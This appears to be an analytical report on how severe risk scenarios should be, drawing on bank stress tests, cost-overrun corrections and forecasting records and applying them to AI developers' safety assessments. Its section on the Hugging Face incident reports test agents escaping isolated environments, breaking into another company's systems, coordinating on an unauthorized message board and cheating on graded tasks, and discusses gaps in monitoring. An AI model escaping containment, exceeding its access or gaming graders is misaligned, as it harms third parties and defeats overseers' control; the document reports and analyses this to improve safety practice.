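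Suppose a bank projected losses of €10 billion in 2014. With the same loans and the same model, the 2016 scenario would have raised them to €13 billion. But the bank also changed its model, which lowered the projection by €2.5 billion, so it reported €10.5 billion. Someone who saw only the two reported totals would conclude that little had changed.

Something similar happened at many banks. Model changes reduced losses most at the banks whose losses would otherwise have risen most under the new scenario. If all the banks had kept their 2014 models, their combined losses would have been about 28 percent higher. At the ten banks where model changes had the largest effect, they reduced losses by an average of 15 percent of the bank's best-quality capital.

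The pattern remained when Niepmann and Stebunovs allowed for changes in the riskiness of the loans, which could have given banks a good reason to change their models. The banks that changed their models most had also predicted actual losses better, so they had the least need for a correction. Investors reacted as if the banks had gained some freedom without becoming safer. After the results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had cut projected losses most, and so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default.

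Niepmann and Stebunovs call this manipulation. They inferred the banks' models from published results, so they cannot show what anyone intended. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the models to become more lenient mainly where the scenario had become more severe. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but its results fed into each bank's capital requirement, which was apparently enough of an incentive.

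### Why the tests could still be unbiased on average

Camara and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about the 2014 test. They used the same approach, which they had devised, to estimate how each bank's losses responded to the economy. They then entered European countries' actual growth, inflation and unemployment for 2014 and 2015, and compared the predicted losses with those in the banks' accounts. Across the sample, the predictions were neither too high nor too low. Large banks were no more optimistic than small ones, and state-owned banks were, if anything, slightly pessimistic. Countries with weak banks did not get milder scenarios either.

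The favorable result is compatible with what Niepmann and Stebunovs found, partly because it concerns the 2014 models, before the changes they criticize. The models' overall accuracy stayed about the same between the two tests, but weaker banks' models tended to improve while stronger banks' models got worse. Supervisors had probably watched the weaker banks more closely.

An average can also hide large errors at individual banks. If one bank underestimates its losses by €2 billion and another overestimates them by the same amount, the average error is zero, but the first bank may still fail. Camara and colleagues found that banks in countries with fragile banking systems tended to underestimate their losses, most clearly in Italy and less so in Spain. They also had to exclude 32 banks that had received state support, because those banks had followed different rules in the test.

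The most important limit is that the adverse scenario never happened. It had output shrinking by an average of 0.9 percent a year, but actual growth was slightly above the baseline of 1.9 percent. The banks' models therefore passed a test of predicting losses in a modest recovery, and nobody knows how well they would have predicted losses in the recession they were built for.

An AI developer could easily draw the same false comfort from its record. If its assessments correctly predicted that 20 models would cause no serious harm in ordinary use, that is little evidence of how they would fare against a determined attacker. Outsiders could not repeat Niepmann and Stebunovs's analysis for AI developers, because developers do not publish their results and assumptions in a form that would let anyone rerun an old test on a new scenario.

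### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test so that refusals would not hide how well the models could hack. This also made the test more dangerous, and OpenAI had not planned for a danger of that size.

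OpenAI was not monitoring the model either. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI says it concentrated its monitoring on models in use inside the company and on frontier training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It considered these the riskiest because they can combine strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor every other use of a model with tools.

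OpenAI ranked its activities by danger and monitored those it ranked highest, which is a sensible way to use a limited budget. But the ranking depended on a mistaken belief about what a model in an isolated test could do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards, but its scenario led it to use them in the wrong places. However, companies tend to do well in retrospective tests because they already know what to look for.

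Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) explains that together they achieved things no single agent could have. A scenario with one misbehaving agent would therefore have been too mild, even if it had described that agent's abilities correctly.

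The agents were trying to do well on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. No one in this incident wanted to do harm, whereas OpenAI's scenarios for cyberattacks had mostly started with a person who did.

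OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later.

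The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems less than a week after the tests resumed. Leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. If staff see a hundred unusual alerts a month and nearly all are harmless, letting one test continue may have been reasonable. OpenAI has not said how many such alerts it had.

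Part of the difficulty was that the alerts looked like ordinary security problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first saw even the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Someone who sees only a security flaw will fix it, when they might have stopped the test if they had noticed that the model kept looking for flaws.

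Some evidence suggests that incentives also played a part. The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the passage quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, and Marcus is a longstanding critic of the company. The model that drove the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the release schedule cannot be the whole explanation. But if the report is right, OpenAI stuck to its underestimate after its own staff challenged it directly, which makes it harder to call the mistake purely honest.

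There is no public evidence of the third cause, a developer reworking a test until its model passed, but this is weak reassurance because outsiders lack the data to check. The one well-documented incident shows that a leading developer seriously underestimated a danger it was actively studying, but a single incident cannot show that AI developers are optimistic in general.

### Cases where developers may have overstated the danger

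The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the fear looks exaggerated.

Biology is a less clear case. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. A laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer found no clear benefit to novices from using AI. The trial was too small to prove the companies wrong, but it suggests they may have overstated the immediate danger.

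The early warning about Astra, on the other hand, turned out to be right, as OpenAI later confirmed.

A precaution can be justified even if it proves unnecessary. If a developer acts whenever it sees a 20 percent chance of danger, and its estimates are accurate, four out of five of its precautions will prove unnecessary. Nobody can tell whether the developer exaggerates the danger without knowing the probability it had in mind, and developers seldom give one.

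Underestimates are also more likely to become public than overestimates. An underestimate can lead to a widely reported break-in, while an overestimate usually leads to safeguards and no incident, which is also what happens when the safeguards were needed and worked. Counting public failures will therefore make developers look more optimistic than they are. Developers also have a reason to overstate danger, since a company that calls its model dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. So the evidence better supports the claim that developers can badly underestimate a danger than any figure for how often they do.

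### Correcting estimates with a record of past errors

The British government corrects for optimism in project cost estimates without first determining what causes it. Treasury guidance tells officials proposing a building or engineering project to raise the estimated cost by a percentage based on how far similar projects have overrun. This is a form of reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the record of comparable projects instead of from its own plan.

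The percentages come from a 2002 study for the Treasury, in which the consultancy Mott MacDonald examined 50 large public projects. Each type of project has an upper percentage, based on past overruns, and a lower one to aim for by the time officials sign the contract.

| Type of project | Lower uplift in capital cost | Upper uplift in capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2% | 24% |
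| Non-standard buildings | 4% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6% | 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% | 200% |

Officials start with the upper figure and reduce it as they deal with the usual causes of overruns. Each cause has a weight, and the weights add up to 100 percent. If officials have dealt with a share m of a cause whose weight is w, the uplift is:

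upper figure × (1 − the sum of w × m over all causes)

Suppose a flood barrier has an estimated cost of £200 million. It counts as non-standard civil engineering, so the upper uplift is 66 percent. Suppose also that overruns have only three causes. A vague business case has a weight of 40 percent, and officials have fixed half of the problem. Uncertain ground conditions have a weight of 35 percent, and surveys have removed four-fifths of the uncertainty. Disputes with contractors, which nobody has addressed yet, have a weight of 25 percent. Together, these measures reduce the uplift by 20 + 28 + 0 = 48 percent, to 66 × 0.52 = 34 percent. The officials should budget about £269 million, compared with £332 million if they had dealt with none of the causes.

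The weak point is that officials can reduce the uplift, and optimistic officials can also overestimate how well they have managed the risks. If they claimed to have dealt with 90 percent of the causes, the budget would fall to about £213 million. That would undo most of the correction, much as European banks' model changes undid a harsher scenario. The Treasury therefore asks for evidence before officials reduce the uplift. Officials who know an uplift is coming could also start from a lower estimate.

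Another version of the method lets the user choose how cautious to be. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the consultancy COWI prepared figures for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004. For rail projects, adding 40 percent to the estimated cost gives an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 57 percent gives an 80 percent chance. A line estimated at £200 million would need a budget of £280 million for an even chance or £314 million for an 80 percent chance. Past projects provide the range of errors, and the user chooses a percentile based on how serious it would be to be wrong.

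AI developers would need a comparable record of their own errors. They would have to write down each assessment before they knew the outcome, with a probability and a date for checking it. Someone would then have to determine what happened, using the same standard each time. The record should cover every assessment, including false alarms, because a list compiled from known incidents would contain only underestimates.

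Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record, but smaller judgments are common, such as OpenAI's decision on June 27 that a test did not need to stop. If staff had put the chance of serious trouble at 1 percent, nobody could tell from that case alone whether they were too optimistic. Over 200 such decisions, each put at 1 percent, about two should go wrong. If the estimates were accurate and the decisions independent, the chance of six or more going wrong would be about 1 in 60. If six did go wrong, the company would have good reason to raise its estimates or stop tests more readily.

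The fewer cases a record of past errors contains, the less useful it is for estimating rare, large errors. If all the cases come from the same kind of process, the chance that the next error will be larger than any of the previous n is 1 / (n + 1). That is about 2 percent after 50 projects but 17 percent after five AI models. AI models are also less alike than bridges. An error record from models that could barely use a computer would have been little help in predicting errors about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Developers would therefore have to weight recent cases more heavily, which leaves them with effectively even fewer cases. Sharing records between companies would help if they defined a serious error the same way.

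## How market and expert forecasts compared with what happened

In 2009, US bank supervisors used forecasters' past errors to build a stress scenario, much as the British Treasury uses past overruns to correct cost estimates. Economists seldom predict a severe recession, but their past errors show how much worse than expected an economy can turn out. The method requires many errors of the same kind. Recession forecasts have produced hundreds, but only a few errors in AI forecasts have been checked, and most of those were underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

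### The 2009 bank test

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes a test of the 19 largest American banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. For the baseline scenario, which represented expected conditions, supervisors averaged three February 2009 surveys of private forecasters to project growth and unemployment. They based house prices on futures prices, which reflect traders' expectations, and on answers to a special survey question.

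The adverse scenario was a longer and deeper recession than the baseline, and the Federal Reserve estimated its probability, which it does not do for its scenarios today. Based on the errors in one survey's forecasts since the late 1970s, it put the chance that unemployment would average at least 10.3 percent in 2010, 1.5 points above the baseline, at roughly 10 percent. The probabilities that forecasters gave in early 2009 implied a chance of about 15 percent that growth would be at least as low, and unemployment at least as high, as in the scenario. Yearly changes in house prices since 1900, which the Federal Reserve also used, implied a chance of about 10 percent that prices would end 2010 a tenth below the baseline.

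The table compares both scenarios with official statistics and, for house prices, with the ten-city index that the supervisors used.

| | Baseline | Adverse scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unemployment, 2009 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Average unemployment, 2010 | 8.8% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Growth, 2009 | −2.0% | −3.3% | About −2.6% |
| Growth, 2010 | 2.1% | 0.5% | About 2.7% |
| House prices over both years | −17% | −27% | About −5% |

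Unemployment exceeded the adverse scenario in 2009, the first year. Supervisors had allowed for it to be 0.5 percentage points above the baseline, and it was 0.9 points above. In 2010 unemployment was still higher than the baseline but within the adverse scenario. Growth never fell as low as in the adverse scenario, so employers cut more jobs than the fall in output would have suggested.

House prices did much better than even the baseline. This mattered more to the banks than the error on unemployment, because the Federal Reserve expected a large share of their losses to depend on house prices. A scenario can therefore be too mild on a prominent variable like unemployment and still be harsh enough on the variables that most affect losses.

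The probabilities also applied to each part of the scenario separately. If unemployment and house prices had been independent, the chance that both would be as bad as assumed would have been about 1 in 100. Job losses and falling house prices tend to come together, so the true figure was probably between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. A developer that sets an attacker's skill, budget and patience each at the 90th percentile might likewise end up with a much less plausible attacker than it intended.

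The scenario also became outdated quickly. By late April, before the supervisors had announced any results, forecasters had raised their prediction for unemployment in 2010 from 8.8 to 9.3 percent. That closed a third of the 1.5-point gap between their earlier prediction and the scenario's 10.3 percent. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that 10.3 percent had become more likely, but didn't change the scenario.

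### Recessions that forecasters missed

The 2009 baseline already included a recession because the economy had been shrinking for a year. Judge points out that supervisors could base their adverse scenario on hardships already under way. Forecasts made before a recession are a much worse starting point.

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared private forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases.

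| Date of the forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Between April and October of the year before, private forecasters lowered their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but by far too little. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost as poor, so official economists had no visible advantage.

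The researchers considered whether forecasters lacked information or avoided predicting bad news because a false alarm may damage a reputation more than a missed recession. Forecasters also missed booms, and even in December of a boom year their growth forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. The researchers took this as some evidence that forecasters lacked information. This pattern fits better with forecasters staying too close to normal conditions, in booms as well as recessions, than with the kind of self-interest that made some banks prefer mild tests.

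The overestimates in the table also exaggerate how biased forecasters are, because they cover only the years that went badly. Forecasts will nearly always look too high in the worst 12 percent of years. Building a scenario with a known probability requires the errors from all years.

In the full record, output fell in 11.7 percent of cases, so a 1-in-10 scenario, set at the threshold of the worst tenth of outcomes, would be a very shallow recession. It would be harsher than almost any forecast from the previous spring, but milder than the average recession. To cover a typical recession, a supervisor would have to set the threshold at roughly the worst 6 percent. This calculation pools rich and poor countries, and a supervisor would want figures for similar economies, but it suggests that a 1-in-10 scenario is modest.

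When supervisors set the scenario also matters. In January 2008, forecasters expected the US economy to grow by about 3 percent in 2009. If supervisors had set an adverse scenario then by subtracting 1.6 points, the gap they later used for growth in 2010, it would have assumed growth of 1.4 percent. Output actually fell by about 2.6 percent. Forecasts made so early deserve a wider gap, but it would have had to be about 5.6 points to match the outcome. A minimum severity that does not depend on forecasts, such as the Federal Reserve's 10 percent floor for unemployment, protects against this kind of failure.

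### What share prices revealed about banks

Share prices change every day and combine the views of many people with money at stake. In *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014) used them to check official stress tests. They assumed a 40 percent fall in the share index over six months, used past price movements to estimate how far each bank's shares would fall, and calculated how much capital the bank would have to raise.

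For example, a bank might have debts of €950 billion and shares worth €50 billion. If its shares lost 60 percent of their value in such a crisis, they would be worth €20 billion. The method requires European banks to have shares worth 5.5 percent of their debt and share value combined. That is 5.5 percent of €970 billion, or about €53 billion, so the bank would be €33 billion short.

For the European banks in both exercises, this method gave a total shortfall of €796 billion in 2010, compared with the official figure of €0.2 billion. In 2011 the figures were €886 billion and €1.2 billion. Acharya and colleagues make a similar comparison for 2014, with a shortfall of €450 billion by the market method and €20 billion by the official one.

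The milder official scenario explains only part of the gap, because the test's pass mark was just as important. European supervisors assumed that share prices in the euro area would fall by about 15 percent. They measured capital against risk-weighted assets, and the rules gave government bonds a weight of zero. When Acharya and colleagues kept the losses from the 2011 test but required capital of 5.5 percent of all assets, the shortfall rose from €1.2 billion to €390 billion.

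The official risk weights misled supervisors about Dexia, for example, which governments rescued three months after it passed the 2011 test. Risky government bonds made up almost a third of its balance sheet, yet it ranked among the safest quarter of banks by those weights. The market measure placed it in the riskiest quarter.

The second half of 2011 provided a partial test, because European share prices fell by 21 percent. Banks that looked risky by the market measure tended to have more volatile shares in those months, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would be a perfect match). For the official risk weights, the correlation was −0.14, which is no better than chance. The market measure had an advantage, since it uses past share price movements to predict later ones. The market-based capital ratio correlated only slightly better than the official ratio with how much each bank's shares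 lost, at 0.34 against 0.29.

Nobody can say whether €886 billion was the right amount, because a 40 percent fall did not happen. The total also depends heavily on the required ratio, which the researchers chose. But European supervisors concluded that the €2.5 billion they had found in their own test was too low, and five months after the test they asked banks for €115 billion.

Market measures are poor rules on their own. They do not cover banks without traded shares or show why a bank is weak. They rise in a panic, when raising capital is hardest, and can look reassuring in a boom. Acharya and colleagues therefore recommend using them alongside official tests.

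### Forecasts of AI progress

The best-documented comparison for AI comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in one of these fields and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers.

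AI improved faster than most participants expected. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
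| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely event does not discredit a forecaster, since things with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, but four together are harder to excuse. These four outcomes were closely related, because a general advance in AI would raise every score, so the evidence is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The chance of all four occurring was at most that of the least likely one, which was 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

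The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Because they did not generally underestimate technology, adjusting their other forecasts to correct for their errors on AI could make those forecasts worse.

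Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the trend either. Accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to people's beliefs about the risk of human extinction, so a developer cannot settle an argument about catastrophic risk by asking which side has the better short-term record. The next group of questions will not have answers until 2030.

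In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how AI would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate. They estimated that recent AI abilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely. For example, a yearly risk of 1 in 300 without AI would rise to between 1 in 150 and 1 in 60.

Most of the experts had said that AI would not match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until 2030, but models did so in early 2025. A company that had timed its safeguards for this critical threshold to the experts' date would have been about five years late.

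The experts may have set the date for the ability too late and still overestimated its danger. Their estimate of the added risk depended on what good test scores would mean in practice, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models that did well on such tests gave novices no clear benefit. A developer therefore needs to record errors in the two forecasts separately.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for the 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete four times out of five. This is a stricter measure than METR's 50 percent horizon. The longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected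 3.5 hours.

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to selected organizations. Going by published results, AI had taken less than three weeks to make most of the progress that experts expected over eight months.

The panel also forecast events too distant to check yet. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a system that outperforms professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. The error on time horizons doesn't justify moving these dates forward proportionally, because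 the 2022 tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and long-term views. But a company that planned only for 2050 would ignore the panel's uncertainty about the date.

### When the trend itself changes

A developer that builds its scenarios from trends alone risks missing a change of pace, even if simple trends do as well as experts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in METR's original data. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found a doubling every 3.6 months. Models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still did worse than people on work that requires judgment.

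A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 10-fold in one year and about 100-fold in two. A scenario based on the old seven-month trend would therefore be too mild by a factor of three after one year and nine after two.

It is also hard to know how long a faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already estimated growth at about 10 times a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. METR's November figure showed no slowdown yet.

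Cyberattack ability has followed a similar course. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that this ability doubles every four months, compared with eight months previously.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests to measure how far individual models departed from the trend. Most of the tests measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. By June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI's later analysis, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend. Having two models from different companies so far ahead suggests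 that the old trend no longer holds, since a single one could be an exception.

The finding applies more to exploiting flaws than to discovering them. In May 2026, 21 large organizations reported 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of model use to help selected organizations look for flaws, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from better ability and how much from greater effort. Mythos Preview found only one real flaw, a minor one, in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Attackers need to find flaws as well as exploit them, so a seven-month lead in exploiting flaws does not mean every kind of cyberattack is seven months ahead.

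Other forecasters have overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, described extremely rapid progress, and forum commenters compared it with that summer's results under *tdko's Shortform* (2025). One of the curves in *AI 2027* projected an 80 percent time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was only 25 minutes in August. Even Mythos Preview had not reached four hours by May 2026.

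*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that forecasters have also revised their published AGI dates in both directions. In the group it tracked, all but one of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, and all who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A bias correction based only on the 2025 changes would have been in the wrong direction a few months later.

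### Why prices reveal little about AI catastrophes

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $100 if an AI-enabled attack kills more than 50 people next year should sell for about $5 when traders think the chance is 5 percent. The price could help a developer that uses California's harm threshold, as long as enough people trade and the rules define "AI-enabled" clearly.

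Market prices can't be used to estimate the probability of a disaster that would prevent payment. A contract that pays $100 if humans go extinct is worth nothing to a buyer, because nobody could collect the money. Its price would be close to zero whether the chance of extinction was 0.1 percent or 20 percent. Prices for contracts on smaller catastrophes are also too low, though by less, if buyers doubt that the exchange would survive. A long wait for payment lowers the price too. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a sure payment of $100 in 20 years is worth $46 today, so a contract with a 10 percent chance of paying $100 then would sell for less than $5.

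Interest rates avoid the need for a payout after the disaster, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save now. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is approximately:

impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (growth in consumption × how quickly extra consumption loses its value)

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting either an AI catastrophe or an AI-driven boom in the next few decades.

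But a high rate would not show whether investors expected faster growth or extinction. Suppose impatience adds 1 point to the rate and each point of growth adds 1 point. With growth of 2 percent and no chance of extinction, the rate is 3 percent. It rises to 5 percent if either growth doubles to 4 percent or the yearly chance of extinction becomes 2 percent. Small extinction risks would also be hard to detect. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, which many people would consider far too high, adds only 0.1 points, less than rates often move in a week for ordinary reasons.

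Insurance prices reflect expected damage only up to the policy's payout limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $100 million, and an attack that causes $100 billion of damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The insurer needs to charge $100,000 a year for this risk, although the expected damage is $100 million a year. The premium would be the same if the attack caused ten times as much damage. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies, which leaves no price for the excluded harm.

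Market prices that aren't alarming are therefore very weak evidence of safety from the disasters that matter most. A company's share price might even rise when it develops an ability that endangers everyone else.

Predictions that can be proved wrong impose some discipline on forecasters where market prices cannot. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that such an attack has happened and look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have led to it. Their report, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October, ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

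Predictions about how an attack would happen are useful for choosing threat models, even if nobody knows how likely an attack is. After an attack, investigators could check each prediction instead of deciding with hindsight what had been obvious, though they would have only one attack to check against. If no attack happens for ten years, the predictions will remain untested, because they apply only if an attack happens.

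### Building a scenario from past errors

In the 2009 method, a supervisor or developer collects the differences between past forecasts and outcomes, takes the difference at a chosen percentile, and adds it to the current central forecast. The percentile can come from the newsvendor rule, which weighs the harm of preparing too little against the waste of preparing too much.

For US unemployment in 2010, the central forecast was 8.8 percent. Errors since the late 1970s gave roughly a 10 percent chance of an outcome at least 1.5 points higher, so the 90th-percentile scenario was:

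8.8 + 1.5 = 10.3 percent

The outcome was 9.6 percent, which the scenario covered. If the supervisors had repeated the calculation in April with the new forecast of 9.3 percent and the same forecast error, the scenario would have risen to 10.8 percent. One success is not enough to confirm that the probability was right, but the method let anyone see where the figure came from and recalculate it.

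A developer should base its scenario on errors in forecasts made about as far ahead as the time it needs to build a safeguard. In recession years, forecasters overestimated growth in advanced economies by an average of 4.7 percentage points in April of the year before, but by only 1.5 points in April of the same year. If a safeguard takes a year to build, using errors from forecasts made only a month ahead would make the scenario too mild.

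Forecast errors in AI are often easier to measure in time than in test scores. Suppose a developer extends the old trend in exploit ability and expects its models to become dangerous in December 2027. To allow for a seven-month lead over that trend, like Mythos Preview's, it needs safeguards by May 2027. With a three-month lead, like GPT-5.5's, it needs them by September 2027. With a 13-month lead, the top of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview, the deadline was November 2026.

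The harder question is which percentile any of these errors represents. The forecasts with a measurable error in time make a very short list:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology threshold, biosecurity experts | 2030 | Early 2025 | About 5 years early |
| 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours, expert panel | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Nearly 8 months early |
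| Exploit ability of Mythos Preview, earlier trend | About November 2026 | April 2026 | About 7 months early |
| 80 percent time horizon of 4 hours, *AI 2027* | End of 2025 | Still 3.1 hours in May 2026 | At least 4 months late |

If errors are independent, the chance that the next one exceeds all n earlier ones is 1 / (n + 1), so it takes nine errors for the largest to serve as an estimate of the 90th percentile, and 99 for the 99th. With only four, a developer could defend any estimate of the 90th percentile from eight months to five years. The four errors also aren't independent, because Mythos Preview accounts for one entirely and provides the outcome for two others. Published examples probably overstate the typical error, because people tend to write about forecasts that failed in a striking way.

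Developers could collect better data by predicting each new model's scores before they train it. A company that released four models a year and predicted ten scores for each would have 40 forecast errors after a year. But an unexpected advance would raise most of a model's scores together, so the 40 errors might provide little more information than four independent ones. At that rate, it would take more than two years to collect nine independent errors.

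## Who chooses the scenarios and who can weaken them

The severity of an AI scenario depends mostly on someone's judgment, because there are so few forecast errors to learn from. At present, the developer's own staff usually make that judgment. The developer knows its model best and can change a scenario within days, but it also pays for the safeguards and loses sales if the model fails. Alternatively, the developer could choose the scenarios and let outsiders challenge them, or a public body could choose them for all developers, as the Federal Reserve does for large American banks.

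A public body has no product to sell, but it may be slow, know less than the company and have its own reasons to avoid a failed test. Bank supervisors are reluctant to reveal bad news they cannot contain, which suggests that a public body testing AI models would need a workable response to failure before it ran a test. If it could only withdraw a model that millions of people use at work, its officials would have a strong reason to choose a scenario the model could pass. A severe test would be easier to run if the body could switch off one dangerous function or limit it to vetted users.

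Judge explains that banks run tests with their own tools in addition to the supervisor's test, and that the banks' own tests show supervisors how well each bank manages risk. AI testing could use both kinds. If a developer's testers found nothing in 200 hours and a public team then broke the model's safeguards in 10, that would expose a weakness in the developer's testing as well as in the model.

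### The Federal Reserve opens its test to comment

For years the Federal Reserve announced its scenario each February and published only partial descriptions of its loss models. In December 2024 it announced plans to disclose the models and take comments on both the models and the scenarios. 鲍 recounts that trade groups for large banks sued it that month for more transparency and a bigger say. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025), the board voted 6–1 in October 2025 to propose the changes.

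The Federal Reserve published documentation for its 21 component models, including their equations and coefficients. Under the proposal, it would seek comments on its scenarios every year and would answer substantive comments on any material change to a model before adopting the change. A change would count as material if it moved any one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

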